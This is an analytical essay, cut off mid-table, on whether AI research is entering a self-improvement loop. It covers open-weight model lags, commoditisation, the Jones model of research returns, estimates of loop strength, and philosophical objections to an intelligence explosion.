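Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that in the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better. When they required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5.

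The true lag is probably longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it noted that some outside companies may host open models badly, which would lower their scores on private benchmarks. Edwards and Emberson also couldn't count unreleased closed models.

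A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in capability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) compared models on an index from Artificial Analysis. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

The market therefore looks most like a commodity market below the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025, open-weight models offered much of the best value at low and medium cost, while closed models had the lowest error rates. They also found that the cost of running frontier models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models were larger and spent longer reasoning. The price of a given capability eventually falls, but by then the best models can do more, and their makers charge for it. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) records prices from $0.01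 to $150 per million input tokens. That range includes very small models and o1-pro, an older model, so it exaggerates the differences among current leading models, but buyers wouldn't pay such different prices for interchangeable goods.

Revenue growth is weaker evidence than it seems. If the price of a commodity falls to a tenth and customers buy a hundred times as much, the industry's revenue still grows tenfold. Profit margins would be better evidence, because competition keeps them low when products are interchangeable. The leading companies' revenue growth is more telling, because their customers could have switched to cheaper models that are only months behind. Those customers must value something about the leading products, whether capability, reliability or the convenience of not switching. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing has also grown,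 from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Investors can pay for some of that spending, so it doesn't measure what customers think the product is worth.

In *Commodity Intelligence*, the writer Venkatesh Rao argues that language models are commodities because they learn mostly from knowledge that people have already absorbed and agreed on, which makes their intelligence much the same everywhere. He reached this view after a chatbot he had built from his own writing kept turning bland as the underlying model's general knowledge entered its responses. This plausibly explains why models sound alike, but it doesn't rule out large differences in what they can prove or build, like those between people who have read the same textbooks.

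### Many runs of a weaker model

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^n,

which is about 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. A few hundred cheap runs could then replace a stronger model that always succeeds, provided someone can tell which answer is right. If the weaker model has no chance of solving the problem, extra runs are useless.

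Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a relevant experiment using a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Models have to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematics, so nobody has to read the failed attempts.

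Epoch AI let five models try each problem once and stopped any attempt that used up its $300 budget or reached 72 hours of work. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different setups, and it solved three more problems. The successful attempts on those three cost between $363 and $1,384 each, more than the original budget allowed. In total, Epoch AI spent over $220,000 to get the five solutions, almost all of it on failed attempts.

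More money therefore produced more results from the strongest model. Epoch AI didn't give the other models the same opportunity, so the experiment can't show how many runs of Sol would equal one of Astra. The results on one problem suggest that the difference wasn't just luck. Astra solved problem 74 in all six of its attempts, for between $47 and $271, and each of the other models failed with a $300 budget. But those models had only one try each, and translating a proof into Lean may have held some of them back. In an earlier case, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean code.

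Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by the end of October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs.

There has been more overlap on other problems. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could all solve the same open problem at least some of the time. After OpenAI announced that Astra, then unreleased, had solved ten major problems, Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quoted the policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk, who said that Sol and Fable had since proved one of the same results in their ordinary chat interfaces. Part of Astra's apparent lead may therefore have come from OpenAI asking it the right questions, although it helps anyone repeating a result to know that there is something to find.

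Extra runs can't always make up for a weaker model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Toby Ord, agrees that for tasks a model can already do with enough inference compute, spending more on inference is often more efficient than further reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks, including many of METR's, that the earlier model couldn't have done with any amount of inference compute. In AI research, finding out which of a hundred proposals is right is also often expensive, because the only way to check is to run the experiments.

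### Skill across different tasks

In September 2026, the best model depended on the task. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. The open-weight lag also varies by task. It was 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

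These differences are modest compared with how much the skills have in common. Zhu compared how ten benchmarks rank models and found a typical correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. A model that does well on one test usually does well on others, at least among the kinds of tests people have built. This may not hold for ordinary work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

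The skill that matters for self-improvement is AI research. A company could be well ahead in mathematics or on an overall index without having a better automated researcher than its rivals.

### How a lead could grow

A company with the best model can use it for its own research before selling it, and Anthropic uses unreleased models internally. If rivals have to work with weaker models and can't compensate by running more copies, the leader's research goes faster than theirs. Its next model is then further ahead, which widens the gap in research speed.

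Rivals are catching up at the same time, so whether the lead grows depends on which effect is stronger. A simple model of this is

yearly change in the gap = (a − b) × gap,

where a is the extra progress that the leader gets from each point of its lead, and b is the share of the gap that rivals close each year by copying, hiring or working out the same ideas. Suppose the gap is 8 points, a is 0.5 and b is 0.75. The leader's better AI adds 4 points in a year and imitation removes 6, so the gap shrinks. If secrecy cuts b to 0.25, the gap grows by 2 points instead. Nobody has good measurements of either number.

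The AI researcher Jeremy Howard thinks that a leading company's private use of its model is the main danger. In a June 2026 thread that Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Howard offered a proposal to companies that say they want to slow self-improvement down: whichever has the top model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else gets access. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite, and so of both advancing the frontier and increasing the imbalance of power. (Howard himself would rather open self-improvement to everyone than slow it down.)

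His proposal would probably lower a and raise b, so it would help limit a lead. But he was too quick to say that it would stop the frontier from advancing, because a rival with access to the top model could use that model to build a better one.

The business school professor Ethan Mollick (2026) suggested a way to see whether private use is already having an effect. He reasoned that if even limited self-improvement is possible, companies should release models and products more often. In June 2026, this seemed to be happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but not at other laboratories. The difference between companies matters because a technique available to everyone should have sped everyone up. But Anthropic and OpenAI could also be releasing more often because they have more staff and chips, or because they are competing with each other and have split their improvements into smaller releases.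 AI that writes code can also speed up product launches without making the underlying models improve faster.

### How rivals catch up

The cheapest way to copy a model is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying its models this way. The imitator avoids much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers, but still needs its own base model and chips.

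A rival may not need to copy the model if it can rent it. Suppose a company spends billions on three generations of models, each of which helps to build the next. A rival that rents the third can use it to help build a fourth without having paid to develop the first two, so the leader's spending would have subsidised its competitor's research.

A company can defend against distillation by keeping its best model private or selling only a weaker or narrower version. It can also limit how much outsiders use a model, forbid them by contract to train competing models on its outputs, and hide its intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful training material. But a model that no outsider can use earns no revenue, and a contract is hard to enforce against a company in another country. A private model can also be stolen, and a thief who obtained its parameters could run it without distillation.

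Even when companies keep their models private, ideas can spread between them because researchers publish papers, talk to one another and change jobs. Sometimes knowing that a rival's approach worked is enough to reproduce it. Gundlach and colleagues found rapid efficiency gains among open-weight models as well as closed ones, so the leading companies evidently can't keep all the important techniques to themselves. Automating research could make leaks rarer, because fewer employees could take techniques to a competitor. If AI does most of the work, fewer people will understand it in enough detail to repeat it elsewhere. But those who do will be more valuable to a rival, particularly if they can explain the method to that rival's own AI.

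A company that knows everything about a leading rival's methods could still fall behind if it can't afford the computing power to use them. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about 4-fold a year and OpenAI's about 3-fold, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

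### The argument that profits fall to zero

Self-improvement could also have the opposite effect and make every company's product the same. Today's companies differ mainly in their software and in the data they collect. They buy similar chips from a few suppliers and train on much of the same public text. If AI could find the best training methods and write the software for running the models by itself, each company would eventually end up with roughly the same methods and software. Customers would then have no reason to prefer one company's intelligence to another's, and competition would push its price down to the cost of the chips and electricity.

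On this view, AI companies, like the wheat farms, could create enormous value and keep almost none of it. Whoever owned something scarce, such as the chips or an unusual collection of user data, would still make some profit.

This argument and the case for a growing lead start from the same premise and differ mainly over timing. If there is a limit to how good software can get on given hardware, the leader will slow down as it approaches that limit, and the others will catch up. Until then, a company could be far ahead. Under this argument, even a few months as the only seller of a system that advanced might repay the investment, or give its owner political power that outlasts the technical lead. The owner could also keep the system to itself and use it to enter other industries. Low profit margins on AI sales wouldn't prevent any of this.

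The assumption that everyone has similar hardware is also doubtful, because companies differ in computing capacity. User data might not stay a minor exception either, since a company with more customers collects more of it. Convergence is still a reasonable expectation in the long run, but whether it happens in the next few years depends on how far current software is from its limit, which nobody knows.

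### A loop without a lead, and a lead without a loop

Memory chips are close to a commodity. Different manufacturers make them to the same standards, and buyers choose largely on price. Engineers use computers that contain memory chips to design the next generation of chips, so the technology helps improve itself without giving any one manufacturer a decisive lead. AI could follow the same pattern. If a free, open-weight model were good enough at AI research, every laboratory could use it to build better models, creating a feedback loop across the industry while prices stayed close to cost.

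The maker of a patented medicine can charge a high price for years because nobody else may sell it, but the medicine doesn't help discover the next one. Similarly, an AI company could have a model that customers strongly prefer, yet gain little from using it in research.

Evidence about prices and profits therefore can't settle whether AI is improving itself. It is relevant to who would benefit and how much money each company would have for its next round of research.

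The gap between companies is more informative, but only if it is measured in time as well as in points. If every company improves by 15 ECI points a year, a rival four months behind trails by 5 points. If they all speed up to 30 points a year, the same four-month lag becomes 10 points. A lag that stayed constant in months while every company accelerated would suggest a shared cause, which could be a self-improvement loop running across the industry or more computing power for everyone.

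A growing lag, measured in months, would fit the idea that leaders are getting more from their own AI than others can copy. It could also mean that they have gained an advantage in chips. If the lag shrank, that would show that others were catching up by imitation, though the leader might still be greatly speeding up its own research and failing to keep the results to itself.

Open-weight models have fallen only slightly further behind the leading models so far. Epoch AI found that they lagged by an average of three months and 7 points between January 2023 and October 2025, compared with four months and 8 points in early 2026. The 90% confidence interval for the later gap is 7 to 11 points, so the gap may hardly have changed.

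A gap in points also depends on which benchmarks go into the scale. Zhu built a similar scale and removed six benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data. This barely changed the ranking of the models, but it did change the distances between them. By one method, the estimated yearly fall in log price went from 0.89 to 0.38. If a gap on such a scale widens by a point or two, the cause could easily be the tests rather than the companies.

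## When a feedback loop becomes runaway growth

Better AI can do more research, which should speed up progress. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. Whether AI research keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger. Most attempts to work this out use a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe ordinary technological progress.

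### The standard model

Let A stand for software efficiency, meaning the amount of AI work that a company gets from a fixed amount of computing power. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let E stand for research effort. In the model, efficiency grows at the proportional rate

growth rate of A = E^λ × A^(−β).

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much faster efficiency grows when research effort increases. With λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. With λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by only 41%.

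The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate unless effort increases.

As long as people do the research, effort grows only if the company hires more of them. With a fixed staff, progress slows as A rises. If λ and β are equal, the company must double its research staff every time efficiency doubles to keep the same pace.

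Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. The number of AI researchers grows in step with A, so A can replace E in the formula:

growth rate of A = A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β).

The outcome now depends on whether λ is larger than β. Researchers often compare the two using the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

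- If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last.
- If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential.
- If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress slows without ever quite stopping.

(Anyone comparing papers should check the notation. Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which has the same threshold of 1 but otherwise takes different values.)

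### A worked example

Suppose A starts at 1 and is growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year. If that rate stayed constant, A would be 2.7 times as large after a year. The table compares this case with two loops, one with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, so r = 2, and one with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, so r = 0.5.

| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 7.0 months | 8.3 months | 9.9 months |
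| Second doubling | 5.0 months | 8.3 months | 14.1 months |
| Third doubling | 3.5 months | 8.3 months | 19.9 months |
| A after 1 year | 4 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| A after 1.9 years | 400 | 6.7 | 3.8 |

When r = 2, λ − β is 0.5 and each doubling takes 2^(−0.5), or 0.71, times as long as the one before. Solving the equation gives

A = 1 / (1 − t/2)²,

where t is the time in years. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero after two years, so A goes to infinity at that date. When r = 0.5, λ − β is −0.5 and each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last. The solution is then A = (1 + t/2)², which is only 36 after ten years.

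After one year, the three paths are still fairly close together. They would be even harder to tell apart if λ were only slightly larger than β. With λ − β = 0.1, the first doubling would take 8.0 months, compared with 8.3 months under exponential growth, even though the formula reaches infinity after ten years.

The ratio r therefore shows whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly. A loop with λ = 1 and β = 0.5 has the same r as one with λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, but its doubling times shrink much faster.

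Ord points out that A measures efficiency, so in this model the amount of AI labour explodes. The AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. But the model could also overstate growth, because it leaves out the extra experiment compute that a growing number of researchers might need.

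### Why nothing reaches infinity

Human population followed a similar curve for most of its history. As Ord recounts, the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. If extended, that pattern also leads to infinity at a particular date. The formula described a very long stretch of history well, but world population growth peaked in the 1960s and has slowed since.

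A given task presumably requires some minimum amount of computation, so software efficiency can't rise forever. Ord adds a less obvious obstacle, the time it takes to go once around the loop, which he calls the generation time. In an equation like the one above, every tiny improvement contributes to further research immediately, but in practice someone has to find the improvement, train a model that uses it and put that model to work.

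Suppose capability starts at 1 and each cycle adds the square of its current value. It goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. If a cycle takes six months, capability grows more than three-million-fold in two and a half years, but it remains finite at every later date. If the same rule applied continuously, capability would become infinite after six months.

Ord shows that capability can reach infinity only if the time per improvement cycle shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite period. Cycles that each took half as long as the last would fit, but cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on would not, even though they also shrink towards zero. Developers might greatly shorten a training run, which now takes months, but they can't cut it to nothing.

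None of this rules out growth that resembles a singularity. In the example with six-month cycles, capability multiplies by 2 in the first cycle, then by 3, 7 and 43, so its doubling time keeps falling. Ord thinks that if the loop is strong enough to accelerate at all, we should by default expect this kind of growth, which is faster than exponential but never infinite.

Since something will stop the acceleration before then, its effect depends on how much room for improvement is left. Even if r is above 1, the acceleration will end soon if software is only two doublings from its limit. Twenty doublings would be a millionfold improvement, and most of it would come quickly near the end.

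### A loop that slows down can still be fast

A low value of r doesn't guarantee gradual progress either. Noahpinion quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who estimates that each automated researcher will do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human, because it would work about ten times as fast and through nights and weekends.

Suppose a company switches to automated researchers and its research effort rises 50-fold overnight, but r is only 0.5, as in the last column of the table. The growth rate jumps from 1 a year to √50, or about 7. Efficiency doubles in six weeks and is 21 times its starting level after a year. The growth rate falls throughout and returns to 1 after about 21 months. By then efficiency has risen 50-fold, compared with less than sixfold at the original rate.

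Patel's argument is mostly about the size of the initial jump, and r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down afterwards. Someone who saw the first year of this example would probably call it an intelligence explosion, though in the strict sense it fizzles out.

### Estimates of the returns to research

It is difficult to measure λ and β separately, but there is a shortcut to r. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the benefit of rising effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This means that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so

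r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort.

The best-known data on whether ideas are getting harder to find come from a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. One of their cases was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the chip industry kept up this pace only by increasing its research effort about 18-fold, so by the end each researcher contributed about one eighteenth as much to the growth rate as at the start.

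This implies a high value of r, even though it may sound like evidence against runaway growth. Forty-three years of Moore's law is about 21 doublings, while an 18-fold rise in effort is only about four, which gives an r of about 5. The doublings would have accelerated if chips could have done all the work of improving chips, but the industry also needed ever more expensive factories. We can't assume that r is the same for AI, but the example shows that ideas can get much harder to find while r stays far above 1.

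The same distinction causes confusion about software. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite the work of Bloom's team, a 2024 survey of estimation methods by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, and a 2025 study by Eth and Davidson as evidence that a key elasticity is below 1. This elasticity, 1 − β, is the percentage change in the rate of technological discovery that results from a 1% increase in existing technology when research effort is fixed. It is below 1 whenever β is positive. That means progress in these fields doesn't accelerate by itself, but it doesn't show that r is below 1.

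Eth and Davidson, by contrast, think r is probably above 1. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, they consider AI that could handle the entire development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing the finished system. To estimate what would happen next, they compare the past growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. They conclude that efficiency has probably grown faster, which puts r above 1 by the formula above.

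Cunningham and colleagues get a value of almost exactly 1. They take a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that pretraining efficiency triples each year, so developers need a third as much computing power each year to reach the same result. They assume research effort also triples. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown about two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

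Other estimates of efficiency growth that they collect would give different answers. A 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues put it at 2.5-fold a year for pretraining at frontier scale. Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5-fold in the same year for the whole training process, and Anson Ho raised that to 10-fold in 2026. Using the same growth in effort for each gives the following range:

| Growth in efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | r if effort triples each year |
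|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at frontier scale | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 2.1 |

The growth of research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI assistants are now a large part of research effort, total effort may be growing much faster than threefold, and r would be lower than in the table. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on compute for these assistants compared with salaries and experiments.

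Noahpinion also reports an estimate by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find and that each unit of progress has required more resources. This makes an explosion less likely. But almost everyone in this debate already assumes that β is positive, and the question is whether it is larger than λ.

Similarly, Naam argues that keeping up the pace of AI progress takes exponentially more resources. That is true, but it would also be true if r were 1, because efficiency would then triple each year only as long as effort tripled too. To show that r is below 1, he would need to show that resources were growing faster than efficiency.

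### Whether today's loop is strong enough

The standard model assumes that AI does all the research, which isn't yet true. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add two steps to the loop. Better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI raises the company's effective research effort, and more research effort makes the software better. The strength of the whole loop is the product of the three responses:

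loop strength = r × (effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency).

If this is above 1, progress accelerates even with no growth in staff or computing power. If it is below 1, progress slows once those inputs stop growing.

They take r to be 1, as above. To link efficiency to capability, they use the observed relationship between training compute and ECI scores, assuming that doubling training efficiency improves a model as much as doubling training compute. A 1% rise in efficiency then adds about 0.065 ECI points. To keep the loop going, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1%, or roughly 15% per full point.

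Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured that directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, so the loop had a little under 60% of the strength needed for runaway growth.

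Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for progress to keep accelerating on its own. Even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and making each person four times as productive doesn't make the company's research four times as fast.

The loop could also be closer to the threshold than this suggests. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the authors expect the benefit per point to be rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent figure would be about 17% a point, above the 15% threshold. The result is just as sensitive to r. With the table's 10-fold estimate of efficiency growth, the threshold falls to about 7%, and even the 9% average would be enough for runaway growth.

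So the calculation helps organise the evidence, but it can't settle the matter. Cunningham and Whitfill, two of the paper's authors, call the calibration "very loose" in a note about the paper for METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

The loop should also get stronger as AI does more of the research. While people do most of it, a large improvement in AI may raise total research effort only slightly. If AI did all of it, doubling the AI's efficiency would double the number of AI researchers, even if they were no smarter. The loop would then be at least as strong as r, unless the researchers ran short of something else. The strength of today's loop is therefore a poor guide to how strong the loop would be in an automated laboratory.

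### Growth spurts

A loop can also be strong enough for runaway growth at first and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. Suppose each uses half the total compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100, the total falls to 50.5% of what it was, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double. Further improvements to the same process will bring almost nothing.

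Some parts of the work have limited room to improve. A kernel that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by many orders of magnitude and may still improve much further.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest early gains where results take little computing power to check, such as making a finished model run faster. Designing a new kind of neural network is harder to automate because testing the design takes more computing power. If so, progress could come in several spurts, each of which could look like the start of runaway growth but would end when the work AI can't yet do becomes the main obstacle.

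### Naam's claim that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak

Naam draws on the same model and estimates the loop's strength at between 0.1 and 0.2, whereas the rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues gives about 0.56.

One way to get from their figure to his is to keep their other values and assume that AI helps research much less. The steps are as follows:

1. A loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, divided by 6.5 for the link between efficiency and capability, gives a gain in research effort of about 1.5% to 3% for each ECI point.
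2. Over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8, that compounds to a gain of between 1.3- and 1.6-fold.
3. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, the gain would have had to be almost 12-fold.

So Naam's figure would be right if AI had made the company's research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, and Cunningham's would be right if AI had made it four times as fast. The lower range is plausible for a whole company in mid-2026, while the higher number comes from asking individuals about their own productivity. A smaller r would also lower the estimate, so someone could reach Naam's range while believing that AI speeds up research by more than 1.6 times.

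"Five to ten times stronger" refers to loop strength, which follows the logarithm of the research speed-up, so the speed-up itself changes by a different factor. In the example above, a fivefold increase in loop strength, from 0.2 to 1, means the speed-up rises from 1.6-fold to almost 12-fold.

The choice of capability scale, by contrast, makes no difference to the result. If Epoch AI doubled every score on its index, each point would add half as much to research effort, but a given rise in efficiency would add twice as many points. The two changes would cancel out. Scale does matter to another of Naam's arguments, that there was no sign of AI progress accelerating. Whether a line looks straight or curved depends on what the vertical axis measures, and a straight line on the ECI can represent exponential growth in something else. Naam also made that argument in September 2026, before METR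 published its assessment of Anthropic.

### Chalmers' argument

Philosophers have approached the same question without estimating any numbers. David Chalmers gave the most careful version of the argument for a singularity in 2010. He used "AI+" for a system more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. In simplified form:

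1. There will be AI as intelligent as people.
2. If there is AI as intelligent as people, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Each premise applies only if nothing intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop. Chalmers supported the second premise by arguing that if people built human-level AI by a method they could keep improving, further improvement would take the AI past human level. Only the third premise requires a feedback loop, and it rests on Good's 1965 argument, applied again to each new system.

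Even if every system designs one more intelligent than itself, intelligence may not rise very far. If each system were 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would increase a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no system would ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the original.

Chalmers saw this and stated the missing assumption, that more intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His argument is therefore valid, but this assumption is much like assuming that r is high enough, and the only way to find out whether it holds is to look at how research progress changes when researchers become more capable.

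### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that machine intelligence can grow fast enough for long enough to support the singularity hypothesis, which holds that growth will accelerate until artificial agents are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such a claim needs very strong evidence, and that its supporters' evidence falls well short.

One of his main objections is that ideas get harder to find, and he cites the history of Moore's law, which shows that progress needs growing effort. But self-improving AI would supply growing effort, and on the figures above, the returns to extra effort in chip research were high enough to make r about 5. His objection is stronger as an argument about how long runaway growth could last. Even if r is above 1 today, it could fall below 1 after several doublings, once researchers had used up the better ideas,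 and the demanding version of the hypothesis requires r to stay high through a great many doublings.

He also argues that a single slow step can hold up the whole process, and that physical limits eventually stop any improvement in hardware. Slow steps are a serious problem for AI research, as the examples of growth spurts and training runs show. Hardware limits matter less for a loop that runs on software alone, though software must have limits too.

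Another objection is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. Thorstad cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement in tasks such as playing chess. Ord has a good reply. Chess strength is usually measured by Elo rating, a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiply a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points each decade therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds, and neither is the more natural measure of chess ability.

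This reply shows only that evidence of this kind can't settle whether intelligence grows exponentially, because there is no agreed way to put numbers on intelligence. For the feedback loop, the relevant measure is how much more research gets done, so Cunningham and colleagues ask what an extra ECI point adds to research effort.

### Whether intelligence has an upper bound

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, made a more radical objection in March 2026. He conjectured that intelligence has an upper limit, because he thinks of it as the efficiency with which a mind turns information into ability, and an efficiency can't exceed some best possible value. He compared making a mind more intelligent to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further polishing changes very little.

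Chollet accepts that even the cleverest people fall somewhat short of the limit. He also accepts that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but he thinks people can get many of these by using computers as tools.

If Chollet is right, Chalmers' AI++ may be impossible, since nothing could be as far above us in intelligence as we are above a mouse. But the standard model of the loop doesn't depend on AI++. In that model, A is the number of AI researchers a company can run, so progress could accelerate even if none of them was more intelligent than a good human researcher. A million such researchers working day and night would accomplish more than one person could with a computer. Chollet's bound would limit how intelligent each of them could get, and a separate bound on software efficiency would limit their number.

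The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower claim that is easier to test. They think relatively few real tasks are like chess, where human limitations matter so much that AI can far outperform people. In many other tasks, they argue, most of the remaining error comes from chance. They predict, for example, that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, because nobody could get much more out of the available information.

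AI research probably includes both kinds of problem. Making a kernel faster is more like chess, since a program can measure each attempt exactly. Guessing which of several ideas will still work in a model 100 times larger may be closer to forecasting an election. Even a much more intelligent researcher might guess only slightly better than today's experts, and would still have to run the experiment to find out.

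## Whether computing power limits the loop

AI research needs labour to think of ideas and write code, and chips to test whether the ideas work, but the standard model treats research effort as a single quantity that AI can multiply. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on its chips, but it does not give the company more chips.

Testing takes a lot of computing power and is hard to avoid, because nobody can reliably predict how a change to a neural network will turn out. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, while final training runs took 10%. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on, so a company with a fixed supply has to divide it between running these systems and testing their ideas.

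### Speeding up part of the work

Suppose AI makes 80% of the work on a project ten times faster and leaves the other 20% as slow as it was. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, so the whole is 3.6 times faster. The general formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k),

where s is the share of the original time that AI speeds up and k is how many times faster that share becomes. Even if k were infinite, the other 20 days would remain, so the whole could never be more than five times faster. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to help with at least 90% of the work.

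If researchers spend those 20 days waiting for experiments, extra AI labour doesn't directly shorten the wait. But the formula assumes that the company keeps doing the same mix of work. The company could instead use cheap AI labour to think harder about each experiment, and run fewer of them. The benefit depends on how well this extra thinking can replace computing power.

### How well labour can replace computing power

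Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. A delivery company with one van won't deliver many more parcels by hiring a second driver, so drivers and vans have a low elasticity. A café can wash its cups by machine or by hand, so dishwashing machines and staff have a high elasticity.

The usual formula is called CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution". With equal weights on research labour L and experiment compute K, it is

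research input = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes √(L × K).

Suppose L and K both start at 1, and a company gets 100 times as much labour with no extra compute. If σ is 0.5 (so ρ is −1), research input rises to 1/(0.005 + 0.5), or about 2. If σ is 1, it rises to √100 = 10. If σ is 2 (so ρ is 0.5), it rises to (5 + 0.5)², or about 30. The table adds other amounts of labour and an elasticity of 0.83, which matters later.

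| Elasticity (σ) | Research input with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
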